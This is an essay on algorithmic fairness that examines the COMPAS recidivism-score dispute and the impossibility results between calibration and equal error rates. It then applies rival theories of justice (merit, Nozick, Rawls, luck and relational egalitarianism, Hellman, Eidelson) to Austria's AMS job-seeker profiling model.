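# Contested injustice, evidence of social hierarchy and the legitimacy of algorithmic decisions

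## What fairness tests check, and the two questions they leave open

Courts, employers, lenders and welfare offices use algorithms to score people, for example on how likely a defendant is to commit a new offense or a borrower is to repay. Researchers in algorithmic fairness have devised statistical tests for these scores. Most of the tests check whether some rate of errors or correct predictions is equal across groups, such as Black and white defendants or men and women. An algorithm can pass such a test and still look illegitimate to its critics, because the groups were unequal before anyone scored them. Whether the critics are right depends on two questions that the tests leave open. The first is which inequalities between groups are unjust. The second is what evidence is enough to show a social hierarchy, a lasting ranking of groups in which some count as inferior and have less power,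 standing or resources. People disagree about both, often along political lines.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Much of the debate goes back to COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a product of the American company Northpointe (now Equivant). In Broward County, Florida, most people who arrived at the jail answered its questionnaire, and the software turned their answers and criminal records into scores from 1 to 10. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

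In May 2016 ProPublica's investigation *Machine Bias* accused the COMPAS risk score of bias against Black defendants. None of the 137 questions was about race, but the reporters had found people like Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old. She had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter and dropped them when a woman shouted, and COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had already served five years for armed robbery, shoplifted tools worth about the same and got a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

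Two cases prove little, but the statistical charge rested on the records of 7,214 defendants with two years of follow-up. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the analysis in full. In it, "reoffending" means a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missed court dates, and "higher risk" means any score above 4.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
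|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk label (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk label (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Had a higher-risk label and did reoffend, as a share of all with that label (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome a score predicts, here 51 and 39 percent. The journalists objected to the error rates. Separation requires false positive and false negative rates to be the same for every group, on the idea that people who go on to behave the same way should be treated the same way. COMPAS fails this test by a wide margin. Among defendants who stayed out of trouble, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk.

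Northpointe answered that the journalists had picked the wrong test. Its own standard was a form of sufficiency, which requires that people with the same score have the same probability of the outcome, whatever their group. The rationale is that people who are equally likely to reoffend should be treated the same. COMPAS does rather well by this standard: about six in ten defendants labeled higher risk reoffended, whichever group they came from. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found the scores approximately calibrated, with Black and white defendants about equally likely to be arrested again at each score. She also examined the complaint that the journalists had set the cutoff for "higher risk" too low, and found that raising it to 7 still left a large gap in the error rates.

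So the two sides disagreed about what to measure, but barely about the data. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey of the dispute and its aftermath, reports a suggestion by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that the rival measures suit people in different positions. A decision maker wants accurate scores and looks at calibration, while a defendant worries about being wrongly labelled and looks at the false positive rate.

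### Why separation and sufficiency conflict

COMPAS could not have passed both tests, and Chouldechova explains why with one line of arithmetic. Write p for a group's base rate, FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for its positive predictive value. Then

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The identity follows from counting alone. In a group of N people, pN will reoffend, and the score flags a share 1−FNR of them. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1−p)N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

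Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 50 percent, 500 people will reoffend and the score flags 300 of them. Since only six in ten flags are correct, it must wrongly flag 200 of the 500 who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40 percent. In the group with a base rate of 30 percent, it flags 180 of the 300 who will reoffend and 120 of the 700 who will not, a false positive rate of about 17 percent. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate.

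Now suppose someone insists on separation and raises the false positive rate in the low-rate group to 40 percent as well. The score then flags 280 people in that group wrongly and 180 correctly. Flagged people have a 60 percent chance of reoffending in the high-rate group but a 39 percent chance in the low-rate group, so the score no longer satisfies sufficiency.

The same arithmetic accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates that the journalists found in Broward County. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the difference in base rates alone would have produced false positive rates of 27 percent for white defendants and 45 percent for Black defendants. The actual rates were 23 and 45 percent.

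Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a more general theorem at about the same time. No score can be both calibrated within each group and balanced between the groups among people with the same outcome, unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* points out that the theorem applies to a judge who estimates risk by instinct as well as to software.

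The conflict also comes in degrees, which matters in practice, since no one expects any of these requirements to hold exactly. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. For such a score the gaps between groups in calibration and in error, suitably weighted, add up to a fixed total: the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups divide between the two outcomes. An adjustment that leaves accuracy where it was can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and an adjustment that costs accuracy makes the total larger. This is some comfort to those who think the best thing to do with a score is to make it more accurate. (Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the sum, though, so a small total is no guarantee that the individual gaps are small.)

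One way to resolve the conflict is to argue that only one of the two requirements matters morally, and people have defended each one. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends calibration. An algorithm can make the best predictions its information allows, without using group membership, and still have unequal error rates, even when base rates are equal. Hedden thinks such an algorithm is not unfair, and he concludes that equal error rates cannot be a condition of fairness. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel add that error rates depend on the wrong things. If many more very high-risk people join a group, its false positive rate may change even though the decision rule stays the same.

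Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, takes the other side. She argues that calibration is about what to believe, while fairness is about what to do. She would look at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because it indicates how a decision maker weighs one kind of mistake against the other. In ProPublica's table, COMPAS makes about three wrong higher-risk labels for every two wrong low-risk labels among Black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants. But a group with more high-risk members will tend to have a higher ratio even under a single cutoff, so a defender of calibration will again attribute the difference to base rates, leaving the dispute unresolved.

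*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of criteria for comparing two groups is complete, however long it is. If the groups' data differ, some other criterion fails even when every criterion on the list holds. The proof represents the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion measures the arrow along only one direction. For any finite list, there are arrows that none of its criteria detect. Unlike the conflict between separation and sufficiency, this problem remains when base rates are equal.

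The theorem is strong, but it relies on the idea that any statistical difference between the groups could be unfair, whether or not anyone has a reason to care about it. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, Erman, Furendal and Möller ask when equality of base rates matters. It seems to matter between men and women, but perhaps not between people with different shoe sizes. No statistic distinguishes the two cases, and they conclude that doing so requires normative analysis.

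Comparisons between groups also miss some wrongs entirely, as Green and Hu (2018) observe in *The Myth in the Methodology*. COMPAS was wrong about roughly a third of the defendants in each group. If that error rate is too high to justify keeping someone in jail, it is too high for every defendant, even if it is equal across groups. No parity test assesses whether a tool's purpose is just. People who work on the tests often admit this. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) urges practitioners not to treat satisfied fairness criteria as proof of justice.

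### Formal and substantive equality

The dispute over measures reflects an older one in political philosophy and law. Formal equality is the principle, usually traced to Aristotle, of treating like cases alike. Applied to decisions about people, it requires a fair contest in which everyone faces the same standard and only their characteristics at that moment count. Formal fairness similarly means judging a decision procedure only by how it treats people at the moment of decision, usually with statistical tests. Separation and sufficiency are both tests of this kind, so the journalists' measure and Northpointe's measure, though sharply disputed, both examine only the moment of decision.

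Substantive fairness also depends on the social conditions that feed into a decision and on what the decision does to people afterwards. It draws on substantive equality, which the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon sets against the Aristotelian principle. She tests for historical disadvantage and targets social hierarchy, which she defines as "social relation[s] of rank ordering, typically on a group or categorical basis". On this view, differences in income, schooling or safety are signs and consequences of hierarchy, which is the core problem. The objection is to caste-like rankings of whole groups, such as white people over Black people or men over women. A chain of command in a company or a social movement is acceptable if those below can hold officeholders to account.

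A college admissions office satisfies formal equality if it looks only at grades and test scores and treats applicants with the same record in the same way. But if Black and white children went to schools of very different quality, the office will also carry that inequality forward. American law contains something of both ideals. A plaintiff who claims disparate treatment alleges that someone treated people differently because of a protected attribute such as race. A plaintiff who claims disparate impact challenges a neutral rule that burdens one protected group more than others, and doesn't have to prove intent.

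Most work on algorithms addresses formal fairness. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) notes that the field pays less attention to structural justice than to non-discrimination. Structural injustice is unjust disadvantage that many ordinary institutions and practices produce together, often with no single wrongdoer, so a test of one decision is poorly suited to detecting it.

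*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) is the fullest attempt to bring substantive equality into the field. Ben Green imagines a risk score that never errs. It would pass both tests, because it would make no errors in either group and its high-risk labels would always be correct. With Broward County's base rates, it would flag 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants, and judges who followed it would jail the two groups at those rates. Green says this would punish Black communities for living under unjust conditions that breed crime, and would make the punishment appear fair.

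It is a good example because it excludes error, leaving a disagreement about the base rates. Northpointe had written that the error gap was "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules", applied to groups that "happen to have different distributions of scores". Green objects to the word "happen". Tim Brennan, one of the company's founders, came close to the same issue when he told ProPublica that a score is difficult to build without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out makes it less accurate. Including poverty improves accuracy because poverty predicts arrest.

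A defender of formal fairness can accept all of this and still defend the score. Many specialists in risk assessment hold that a tool should give the decision maker accurate information, and that correcting the injustices behind a disparity is not its job. Some researchers go further and propose that the algorithm be as accurate as possible, while the officials who use it pursue equity openly in deciding what to do with its predictions. On this view, the perfect score has done everything a prediction can do, and any wrong lies in the schools and housing that came before it or the detention policy that came after. Green would agree about where the wrong lies, but he objects that an analysis that stops at the score never examines it, and that certifying the score as fair can make the detention policy look better than it is.

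A decision is legitimate if the power to make it in this way is justified to the people subject to it. Perceived legitimacy, which surveys can measure, is whether people in fact accept the decision, or the institution behind it, as rightful. The two can differ. Defendants might trust COMPAS because they have never seen how it works (Northpointe kept the calculations secret), and they might distrust a procedure that has an excellent justification. Critics who call a score illegitimate despite its good test results mean that its use isn't justified, so an opinion poll would not refute them.

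### Green's three steps and the case of pretrial detention

Green proposes a three-step procedure for deciding when formal tests are enough. It starts from a concern about inequality in some decision.

The first is diagnosis, in which the analyst asks whether the disparities in the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decision and its consequences make a hierarchy worse. If the answer to both is no, the analyst goes back to formal tests, which Green does not object to in that case. Otherwise the analyst looks for reforms.

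There are two kinds of reform, relational and structural. Relational reform reduces the disparity that feeds into the decision. Green takes this idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Martha Minow, who look beyond the distribution of goods to how dominant groups have arranged institutions and norms. Structural reform reduces the damage an unfavorable decision does. It draws on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who objects to societies that make opportunity depend on a few high-stakes contests, or "bottlenecks". The analyst settles on reforms before asking whether an algorithm could help with any of them, and sometimes it could not.

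The arithmetic of the COMPAS dispute shows fairly clearly what each kind of reform would change. Relational reform acts on p, the base rate. If the groups' base rates converge, separation and sufficiency stop conflicting. Structural reform leaves p alone, but another of Chouldechova's results shows its effect. She considers a rule that gives people labeled low-risk a short penalty and people labeled high-risk a long one. Among people who will not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average penalties is then the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. With the Broward County error rates and penalties 100 days apart, Black defendants who will not reoffend spend on average 21 days longer in jail than their white counterparts. If the penalties are only ten days apart, the gap is two days, even though the score's error rates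 are just as unequal as before.

For pretrial detention, Green answers yes to both diagnostic questions. He attributes the difference in recidivism between Black and white defendants to past and present discrimination. He thinks skewed arrest data explain part of the difference but cannot explain all of it, and he rejects chance and inherent difference as explanations. Detention then makes matters worse, because defendants who wait in jail lose their freedom, are more likely to be convicted and have poorer job prospects afterwards.

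For relational reform, he suggests repealing offenses that lawmakers created to subjugate minorities and widening access to education, welfare and affordable housing, each of which has reduced crime in studies he cites. For structural reform, he would detain fewer people at every level of risk, respond to high risk with material and social support, and reduce the later effects of detention on convictions and jobs. He reports that several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanors and non-violent felonies without a rise in recidivism. He also cites Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang, who found that detention prevents some crime while it lasts but makes the defendant more likely to commit crime later, with no net effect on future crime.

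This evidence supports the structural proposals more directly than the relational ones. It is weaker than a controlled comparison, because it shows only that recidivism did not rise after a policy change. The places in question also changed their policy for lesser charges, so it is unclear what would happen with defendants accused of serious violence, for whom support for detention is presumably strongest. The relational proposals would take a long time to work. Better schools may narrow the gap in base rates in twenty years, but judges have to make bail decisions in the meantime.

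Algorithms have a modest place in the plan. Officials could use them to enroll people in benefits they qualify for, clear old criminal records (as several states already do) or direct support to high-risk defendants. Researchers could use statistics to document what a policy does, as they did with police stop-and-frisk. Green points to studies in which risk scores that advise judges did not produce the expected increase in releases, largely because judges responded to them in punitive and racially biased ways.

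If relational reform succeeded, it would escape the impossibility of fairness, as his title promises, because equal base rates are one of the two exceptions to the theorem. Sahlgren (2024), in *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, makes a cautious case that it could succeed, and that collective efforts to remove the inequalities behind a decision might over time make both requirements attainable together. Erman and colleagues are more skeptical. They remark that almost any ideal becomes attainable if one narrows the setting enough, and that it may sometimes be better to accept unequal base rates for the sake of a model that serves more people. Structural reform offers no mathematical escape. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* makes this clear for the proposal to offer support to high-risk people, since a prediction of who needs help will also be miscalibrated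 or have unequal errors when base rates differ. But a wrong label matters less when it brings help than when it brings jail, which seems a real gain, though a smaller one than "escape" suggests.

### A diagnosis without neutral answers

The rest of the procedure depends on the diagnosis. An analyst who answers no returns to calibration and error rates and never considers the reforms. Green acknowledges that the procedure can do little to secure the answer he thinks correct. He writes that the diagnostic questions involve "contested notions of what types of inequalities are unjust" and equally contested views of what proof of a hierarchy would suffice. He cites the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's distinction between expansive and restrictive views of antidiscrimination, and infers that simply asking whether a hierarchy is present will not produce agreement.

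He adds that proponents of formal fairness tend to answer no to both questions, even about pretrial detention. This is his own observation, not the result of a survey, and it may conflate two attitudes. Some people deny that the gap in base rates reflects a hierarchy. Others think it may well reflect one, but that the builder of a risk score is the wrong person to act on it. Both groups end up with formal tests in Green's flowchart, but it would take different arguments to change their minds. He also suggests that companies and politicians like formal fairness because it lets them say they support fairness without giving up anything of substance. No doubt some do, but this only explains why the view is popular and has no bearing on whether it is true.

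A defender of formal fairness can object that the method presupposes its answer. The diagnostic questions are about hierarchy, which is MacKinnon's concept. Someone who believes that an inequality is unjust only if it results from identifiable acts of discrimination, or that groups are the wrong thing to compare, has no way to express that belief except to answer no. In the pretrial case, Green treats that answer as an obstacle to overcome. His remedy is to give disadvantaged communities a strong voice in the diagnosis, because he thinks they are generally better at recognizing hierarchies. But a skeptic who doubts that a hierarchy exists is unlikely to accept this as a neutral way of finding out.

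Green in effect accepts the charge and replies that it applies to everyone else too. He says that questions of this kind have no neutral or objective answers, and that the goal of social justice is among the concepts the philosopher W. B. Gallie called "essentially contested", meaning that they resist any single, undisputed definition. Green and Hu had already argued that formal methods carry commitments of their own, quoting the philosopher Roberto Unger, who calls neutrality an "illusory and ultimately idolatrous goal". On this argument, an analyst who checks COMPAS only for calibration has accepted the existing base rates as the starting point for a decision about jail. That is also a position on which inequalities matter, though it is easier to overlook because it involves leaving something out.

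The reply works against anyone who claims that formal tests are fair because they take no sides, but not against a defender who admits to taking a side and gives reasons, such as that officials should not act on disputed theories of history, or that public safety has to come first while the reforms take effect. If no answer to the diagnostic questions is neutral, then Green's answer of yes is not neutral either, and he needs to give reasons for it that someone who begins by answering no could at least weigh. His procedure does not supply those reasons, and he does not claim that it does. He describes it as a compass and says that pursuing it will take political struggle.

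Sahlgren argues in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* that formal methods and their more socially minded alternatives address different questions and can complement one another, so nobody has to choose between them wholesale. Green and Hu point out that the impossibility theorems show that there are no easy answers, which is different from showing that there are no right ones. The same distinction applies to formal and substantive fairness, so the difficulty of choosing between them doesn't make the choice a matter of taste. Two people who disagree about whether the gap between 51 and 39 percent in Broward County is an injustice may disagree about how the gap came about or about what would make such a gap unjust. Evidence can bear on the first question, but they need an argument about justice to address the second.

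## Rival accounts of which inequalities are unjust

Political philosophers disagree about what makes an inequality unjust, and their accounts are easiest to compare on a single case. Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), built a statistical model to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. The model gave women lower scores than men with otherwise identical records.

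### The Austrian model

The AMS began developing the model in 2016, hoping to make spending on job seekers more efficient. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, lists the inputs: age group, sex, citizenship, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, previous career, the regional labor market and how long the person's case had been open. The scores sorted people into three groups.

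| Group | Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A (high) | More than 66% chance of at least 90 days' work within 7 months | Less, since the AMS expected them to find work without training |
| B (medium) | Everyone else | Most |
| C (low) | Less than 25% chance of at least 180 days' work within 2 years | Less, with supervision by an outside institution |

The AMS believed that expensive programs did little for people in groups A and C, so it planned to concentrate its money on group B.

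Synthesis, the company that built the model, published one illustrative set of coefficients in 2018. The model is a logistic regression in which being female lowers the log odds of finding work by 0.14, which multiplies the odds by about 0.87. Care duties lower the log odds by another 0.15, but only for women. If a man has a 50 percent chance of finding work, a woman with the same record has a chance of about 46.5 percent, or about 43 percent if she has care duties.

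That difference is modest, but the cutoffs can magnify it, sometimes to a woman's disadvantage and sometimes to her advantage. The full system had 96 separate models, but suppose, for simplicity, that all of them gave sex the same weight. A man with a 27 percent long-term chance is in group B, while a woman with the same record has a 24 percent chance and is in group C. At the upper cutoff, a man with a 67 percent short-term chance is in group A and gets little help, while a woman with the same record has a 64 percent chance, which puts her in group B, the group that gets the most help.

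The service's president at the time defended counting care duties only for women by saying that such duties had very little observable effect on men's prospects. The AMS also argued that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labor market. That may well be true, but a description of the labor market doesn't determine who should get training. The AMS could have used the same scores to give group C the most help.

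Allhutter and colleagues (2020) also argue, in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, that groups that already do badly in the labor market are more likely to be placed in group C, where they get less support. If they then do worse, their results enter the data for the next version of the model and lower their scores again. The researchers object to treating women as a homogeneous group, since employers in some sectors prefer them to men. They acknowledge that advisers could depart from the scores. A policy of equal funding for men and women might also have reduced the effect, but the AMS had recently dropped it. The researchers analyzed documents, mostly from before and during the test phase, so the feedback loop is a reasonable prediction rather than something they observed.

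Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, a few months before the AMS was due to make it compulsory for advisers. The authority found no sufficient legal basis for the system and considered it a form of automated decision-making, which the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, but a higher court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, set this judgment aside in 2023. The higher court did, however, accept the employment-service statute as a clear enough basis for processing the data, according to the headnote on gesetzefinden.at (2023).

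On 1 September 2025 the lower court ruled for the AMS again. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court did so because advisers kept full authority over the decision and could override the score. Only an extraordinary appeal remained open. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* adds that people in group C would have kept access to 90 to 95 percent of support measures and lost only expensive specialized training.

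The AMS gained little from the victory. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had to delete the data and everything it had developed in 2020, and that its head, Johannes Kopf, has no plans to revive the project.

The litigation was about data protection, and a lawful system can still treat people unjustly. Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, shares Green and Hu's doubts about neutrality but grants that some of the existing social order is worth preserving. So even if the AMS model helped preserve that order, its critics still need to explain why women's lower prospects are an injustice.

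### Merit and formal equality

As a moral position, formal equality means that jobs should go to the best-qualified applicants and that nobody should be denied one because of an irrelevant trait, such as a parent's rank or their own sex. In *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) consider it too weak on its own but think it arguably deserves a place as a baseline, because it was a great advance on hereditary privilege.

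Someone who holds this view needs to know how Austrian employers choose whom to hire. The gap is unjust if employers turn down women who are as well qualified as the men they hire, but not if they always take the best candidate and women on average have less of the relevant experience.

The coefficient of −0.14 is compatible with any of these cases. It is the difference that remains after the model adjusts for education, career history and the other inputs. Discrimination would leave such a difference, but so would anything the model measures badly. For example, the model divides occupations only into production and services, so if women in services tend to look for work in fields with fewer vacancies, the effect of that shortage will appear as an effect of sex. The coefficient can also understate discrimination, because an employer who refused to hire a woman five years ago has already damaged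 her career history, which the model counts separately.

The AMS's decisions raise a different difficulty, because it isn't obvious which job seekers are "like cases". *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) discusses a fairness measure that computer scientists based on Aristotle's maxim, though they admitted they did not know where the measure of similarity it requires would come from. If similarity means having the same record, the AMS model treats like cases differently because of sex. If it means having the same chance of work, the man and the woman are not alike, and a model that ignored sex would wrongly treat them as if they were.

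For a place on a training course, though, the relevant qualification is presumably how much the course would help. The Austrian research institute WIFO evaluated the model in *Algorithmic Profiling* and found no systematic evidence that programs were less effective for people with low predicted prospects than for people with medium ones. Moving resources from the low group to the medium group therefore did not bring the expected efficiency gains. If that is right, the AMS planned to treat people who stood to benefit equally differently, and a believer in formal equality can object to the tiers themselves, whatever weight the model gives to sex.

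Critics of formal equality usually reply with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In a society that prizes warriors, any child may compete to become one. The contest is formally fair, but warriors' families always win because only their children get enough food and training. Arif Khan and colleagues call this the "before" problem. They also describe an "after" problem, in which winners gain experience that helps them win the next contest. In their example, a bank gives its female employees smaller portfolios and slower promotions, then years later fills a senior post strictly on merit. A man gets the post, and the original discrimination now looks like a difference in qualifications. Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering".

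Responsibility for correcting unequal schooling is probably best divided among institutions. An employer with one vacancy cannot make up for twenty years of schooling, but employers can follow a rule about qualifications and courts can check it. This reasoning applies less well to an employment service, because its training programs are among the few places where adults can acquire qualifications they missed earlier.

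### Entitlement and past wrongs

Robert Nozick rejected the idea that a just distribution has to match merit or any other pattern. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he argued that people are entitled to what they have if they acquired it without wronging anyone, or received it by free exchange or gift from someone who was entitled to it. In his best-known example, a million fans each choose to pay an extra 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else has. Nozick thought that if the money was rightfully the fans', nobody has grounds to complain about where it went. To restore the earlier distribution, a state would have to keep interfering with people's choices.

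Nozick would therefore not treat a gap in job prospects as evidence of injustice. He would need to know whether force, theft or fraud had produced it. On this view, an employer who refuses to hire mothers wrongs no one, because he has only declined to make a contract. Arif Khan and colleagues conclude that libertarianism is not a theory of equal opportunity, and Nozick might well have agreed. He would have objected to the AMS whatever its tiers, because it redistributes money that the state collects by compulsion.

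But Nozick's theory also requires people to rectify past injustice. They have to estimate how things would have gone if no one's rights had been violated, and compensate those whom the violation left worse off. This gives a Nozickian some reason to look into the Austrian gap. Until a reform in 1975, Austrian family law allowed a husband to forbid his wife to take a job, and Nozick counts such legal coercion as a wrong. It is much harder to say how much of today's gap that law explains. Most of the women who lived under it have retired. A 30-year-old job seeker may have lost nothing because of it, or she may have grown up poorer because her mother could not work.

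The principle may cast doubt on almost all property, because nearly all of it has some conquest, theft or legal exclusion in its past. If nobody can trace the effects, we can't tell whether present holdings are just. A Nozickian can answer that this is a problem of evidence, and that missing records don't make history irrelevant. That seems fair, but the same lack of evidence prevents a Nozickian from using the theory to defend the present distribution. Nozick warned against using it to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments unless rectification clearly could not justify the scheme. He also allowed that past injustices might be great enough to require a more extensive state for a time.

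### Talent, choice and luck

John Rawls thought that open competition was not enough. His principle of fair equality of opportunity, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), requires that people with the same native talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. Arif Khan and colleagues sum it up as "Equally talented babies should have equal life prospects". They point out that this is difficult to apply when an algorithm makes a decision about an adult, who has usually missed the chance to develop by then. (A decision about training is something of an exception.)

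Under the principle, the Austrian gap is unjust if girls and boys with the same talents and ambitions grow up to have different chances of work. Nobody can observe native talent apart from upbringing, so computer scientists who turn the principle into a test for groups assume that talent and motivation are equally distributed across them. Any gap in success then counts as unequal opportunity.

The assumption about motivation is the weaker one. Women do more unpaid care work, and perhaps some of them want to. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), Susan Moller Okin objected that Rawls had taken the family largely for granted. Girls who expect to do most of the caring will choose their training accordingly. Taking their ambitions as given then makes an unjust upbringing look like a difference in taste. Rawls answered in 1997 that a just society may have to allow a traditional division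 of labor within families if it is fully voluntary and neither results from nor leads to injustice. A Rawlsian who accepts this answer can't judge the effect of care duties on women's prospects without knowing how free the women were to arrange things otherwise.

Luck egalitarians go further than Rawls. People choose neither their talents nor their parents, so it seems odd to correct for one and not the other. This view grew out of Ronald Dworkin's work in 1981, which distinguished the results of choices, including deliberate gambles, from "brute luck", such as being struck by lightning. On this view, a disadvantage is unjust if it comes from brute luck. Nobody chooses their sex, so the disadvantage behind the coefficient of −0.14 is unjust even if no employer has discriminated. The same is true of a health impairment. A luck egalitarian would probably want to give more help to group C, because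 many people in it have poor prospects through no fault of their own.

Care duties are a harder case for luck egalitarians, because having a child is often a choice. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Anderson objected that luck egalitarians would leave people who give up paid work to care for others to bear the resulting losses themselves. Luck egalitarians have a reasonable reply in the Austrian case. By the service's own account, care duties lower women's chances of work and hardly affect men's. A mother and a father may have made the same choice to have a child, but she didn't choose the greater harm to her job prospects. This reply doesn't help a mother who is worse off than a childless woman, so Anderson's objection still applies to that inequality.

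Applying the theory also requires information that an employment service may not be entitled to collect. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the AMS model left out motivation, addiction, debts and housing, which are the kinds of facts that bear on whether someone is unemployed by choice. Asking about them to decide who deserves help would be intrusive and often humiliating. A luck egalitarian can reply that the theory defines injustice without requiring officials to investigate everyone's past, so officials may use general rules. But then the theory gives the AMS little guidance about individuals.

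### Equality as a relation between people

Anderson concluded that the purpose of equality is to end oppression and let people live together as equals, and that luck egalitarians had mistaken this purpose. In her view, the distribution of goods matters mainly because it affects how people relate to one another. Iris Marion Young had made a similar argument in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), which described oppression as exploitation, marginalization, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence.

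Young later explained how such an injustice can arise without a culprit. The standard example of structural injustice comes from *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), where she imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her apartment and cannot find another she can afford within reach of her job. The landlords and agents Sandy deals with behave legally and even kindly, but she still faces homelessness.

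A relational egalitarian would judge women's lower job prospects by their effect on women's power and standing. To a relational egalitarian, the gap is unjust if it makes women depend on a partner's income, so that it is harder to leave the partner or refuse an unwelcome demand, even if the gap began with choices that nobody forced. If men and women had equal power and standing anyway, a small gap in the odds of finding work would hardly matter. The label may also do harm, since Allhutter and colleagues worry that classifying people as hopeless can lead to the loss of resources that makes the classification come true. A relational egalitarian could object to the label even if the lost courses were useless, because a public office would be treating a group of citizens as a poor investment.

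It also matters which group is behind. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, note that many fairness metrics are symmetric, meaning the result stays the same if the groups trade places. To Anderson or Young, a model that subtracted 0.14 for being male would raise a different issue, unless men also ranked below women in wider society.

Skeptics think the idea of hierarchy is too elastic, because almost any difference between groups can be described as subordination. A couple who have divided work and care in the traditional way, for example, may resent hearing their marriage described like that. Defenders reply that dependence has signs one can check, such as who controls the household's money and how each partner fares after a separation. Anderson also specifies that people are owed the ability to escape oppressive relationships and to take part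 in economic and political life as equals. This makes the theory less elastic, though people can still disagree about how much dependence is too much.

### Building on a wrong or sustaining a pattern

All these theories apply to the gap in prospects, and only indirectly to decisions based on predicting that gap. The legal scholars Hellman and Benjamin Eidelson address such decisions directly.

Hellman argues for a duty not to compound injustice, that is, not to use a wrong someone has suffered, or its effects, as a reason to make that person still worse off. One of her examples is an insurer that charges battered women more because they are at greater risk of injury or death. Hellman objects to this even if the insurer has calculated the risk correctly, because it takes the violence against these women as a reason to charge them more. She thinks a strong enough reason can outweigh the duty.

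To make this charge against the AMS, a critic has to show that a woman suffered an injustice, that it lowered her score, and that the AMS gave her less help because of it. The case is clear if an employer dismisses a woman for becoming pregnant, the resulting gap in her career history lowers her score, and she loses a training place because of the lower score. The coefficient for sex is less clear, because it applies to every woman, including those whom no employer has wronged, and it reflects how other women have fared. If the lower score moves a woman from group A to group B, the AMS gives her more help, which Hellman has no reason to oppose.

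The first step also depends on some other theory of injustice. If the employer only preferred men and broke no contract, a Nozickian would deny that there was any wrong to compound.

Eidelson, in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), doubts that this duty explains what is most worrying about prediction. Two women might lack the same two years of experience, one because of a discriminatory dismissal and the other because of an illness. They need training equally, so it seems strange that only the first should have a complaint if the AMS refuses them. Hellman can reply that penalizing the first woman involves the AMS in someone else's wrongdoing, whereas illness is not a wrong, and the second woman may still have a claim based on need. This distinction is reasonable, but it does more to explain why the AMS should consider itself implicated than why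 one woman should get a training place before the other.

Eidelson puts more weight on patterned inequality. An accurate procedure detects and reproduces existing differences between groups. If this keeps a group behind in many areas of life, people come to associate the group with low status, and its members have fewer opportunities. This objection applies whether or not the pattern began with a wrong.

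Eidelson's critic therefore has to show that women's disadvantage is lasting and broad enough to affect their status or opportunities, and that the tiers would sustain or worsen it compared with some other way of allocating training. She does not have to reconstruct the history. The feedback loop that Allhutter and colleagues describe would be good evidence if someone had measured it, for instance by comparing women's later employment in offices with and without the tiers. The evidence about the system is mixed. People in group C would have kept most kinds of support, which limits the harm, but WIFO's findings suggest that the training they would have lost could have been as useful to them as to group B.

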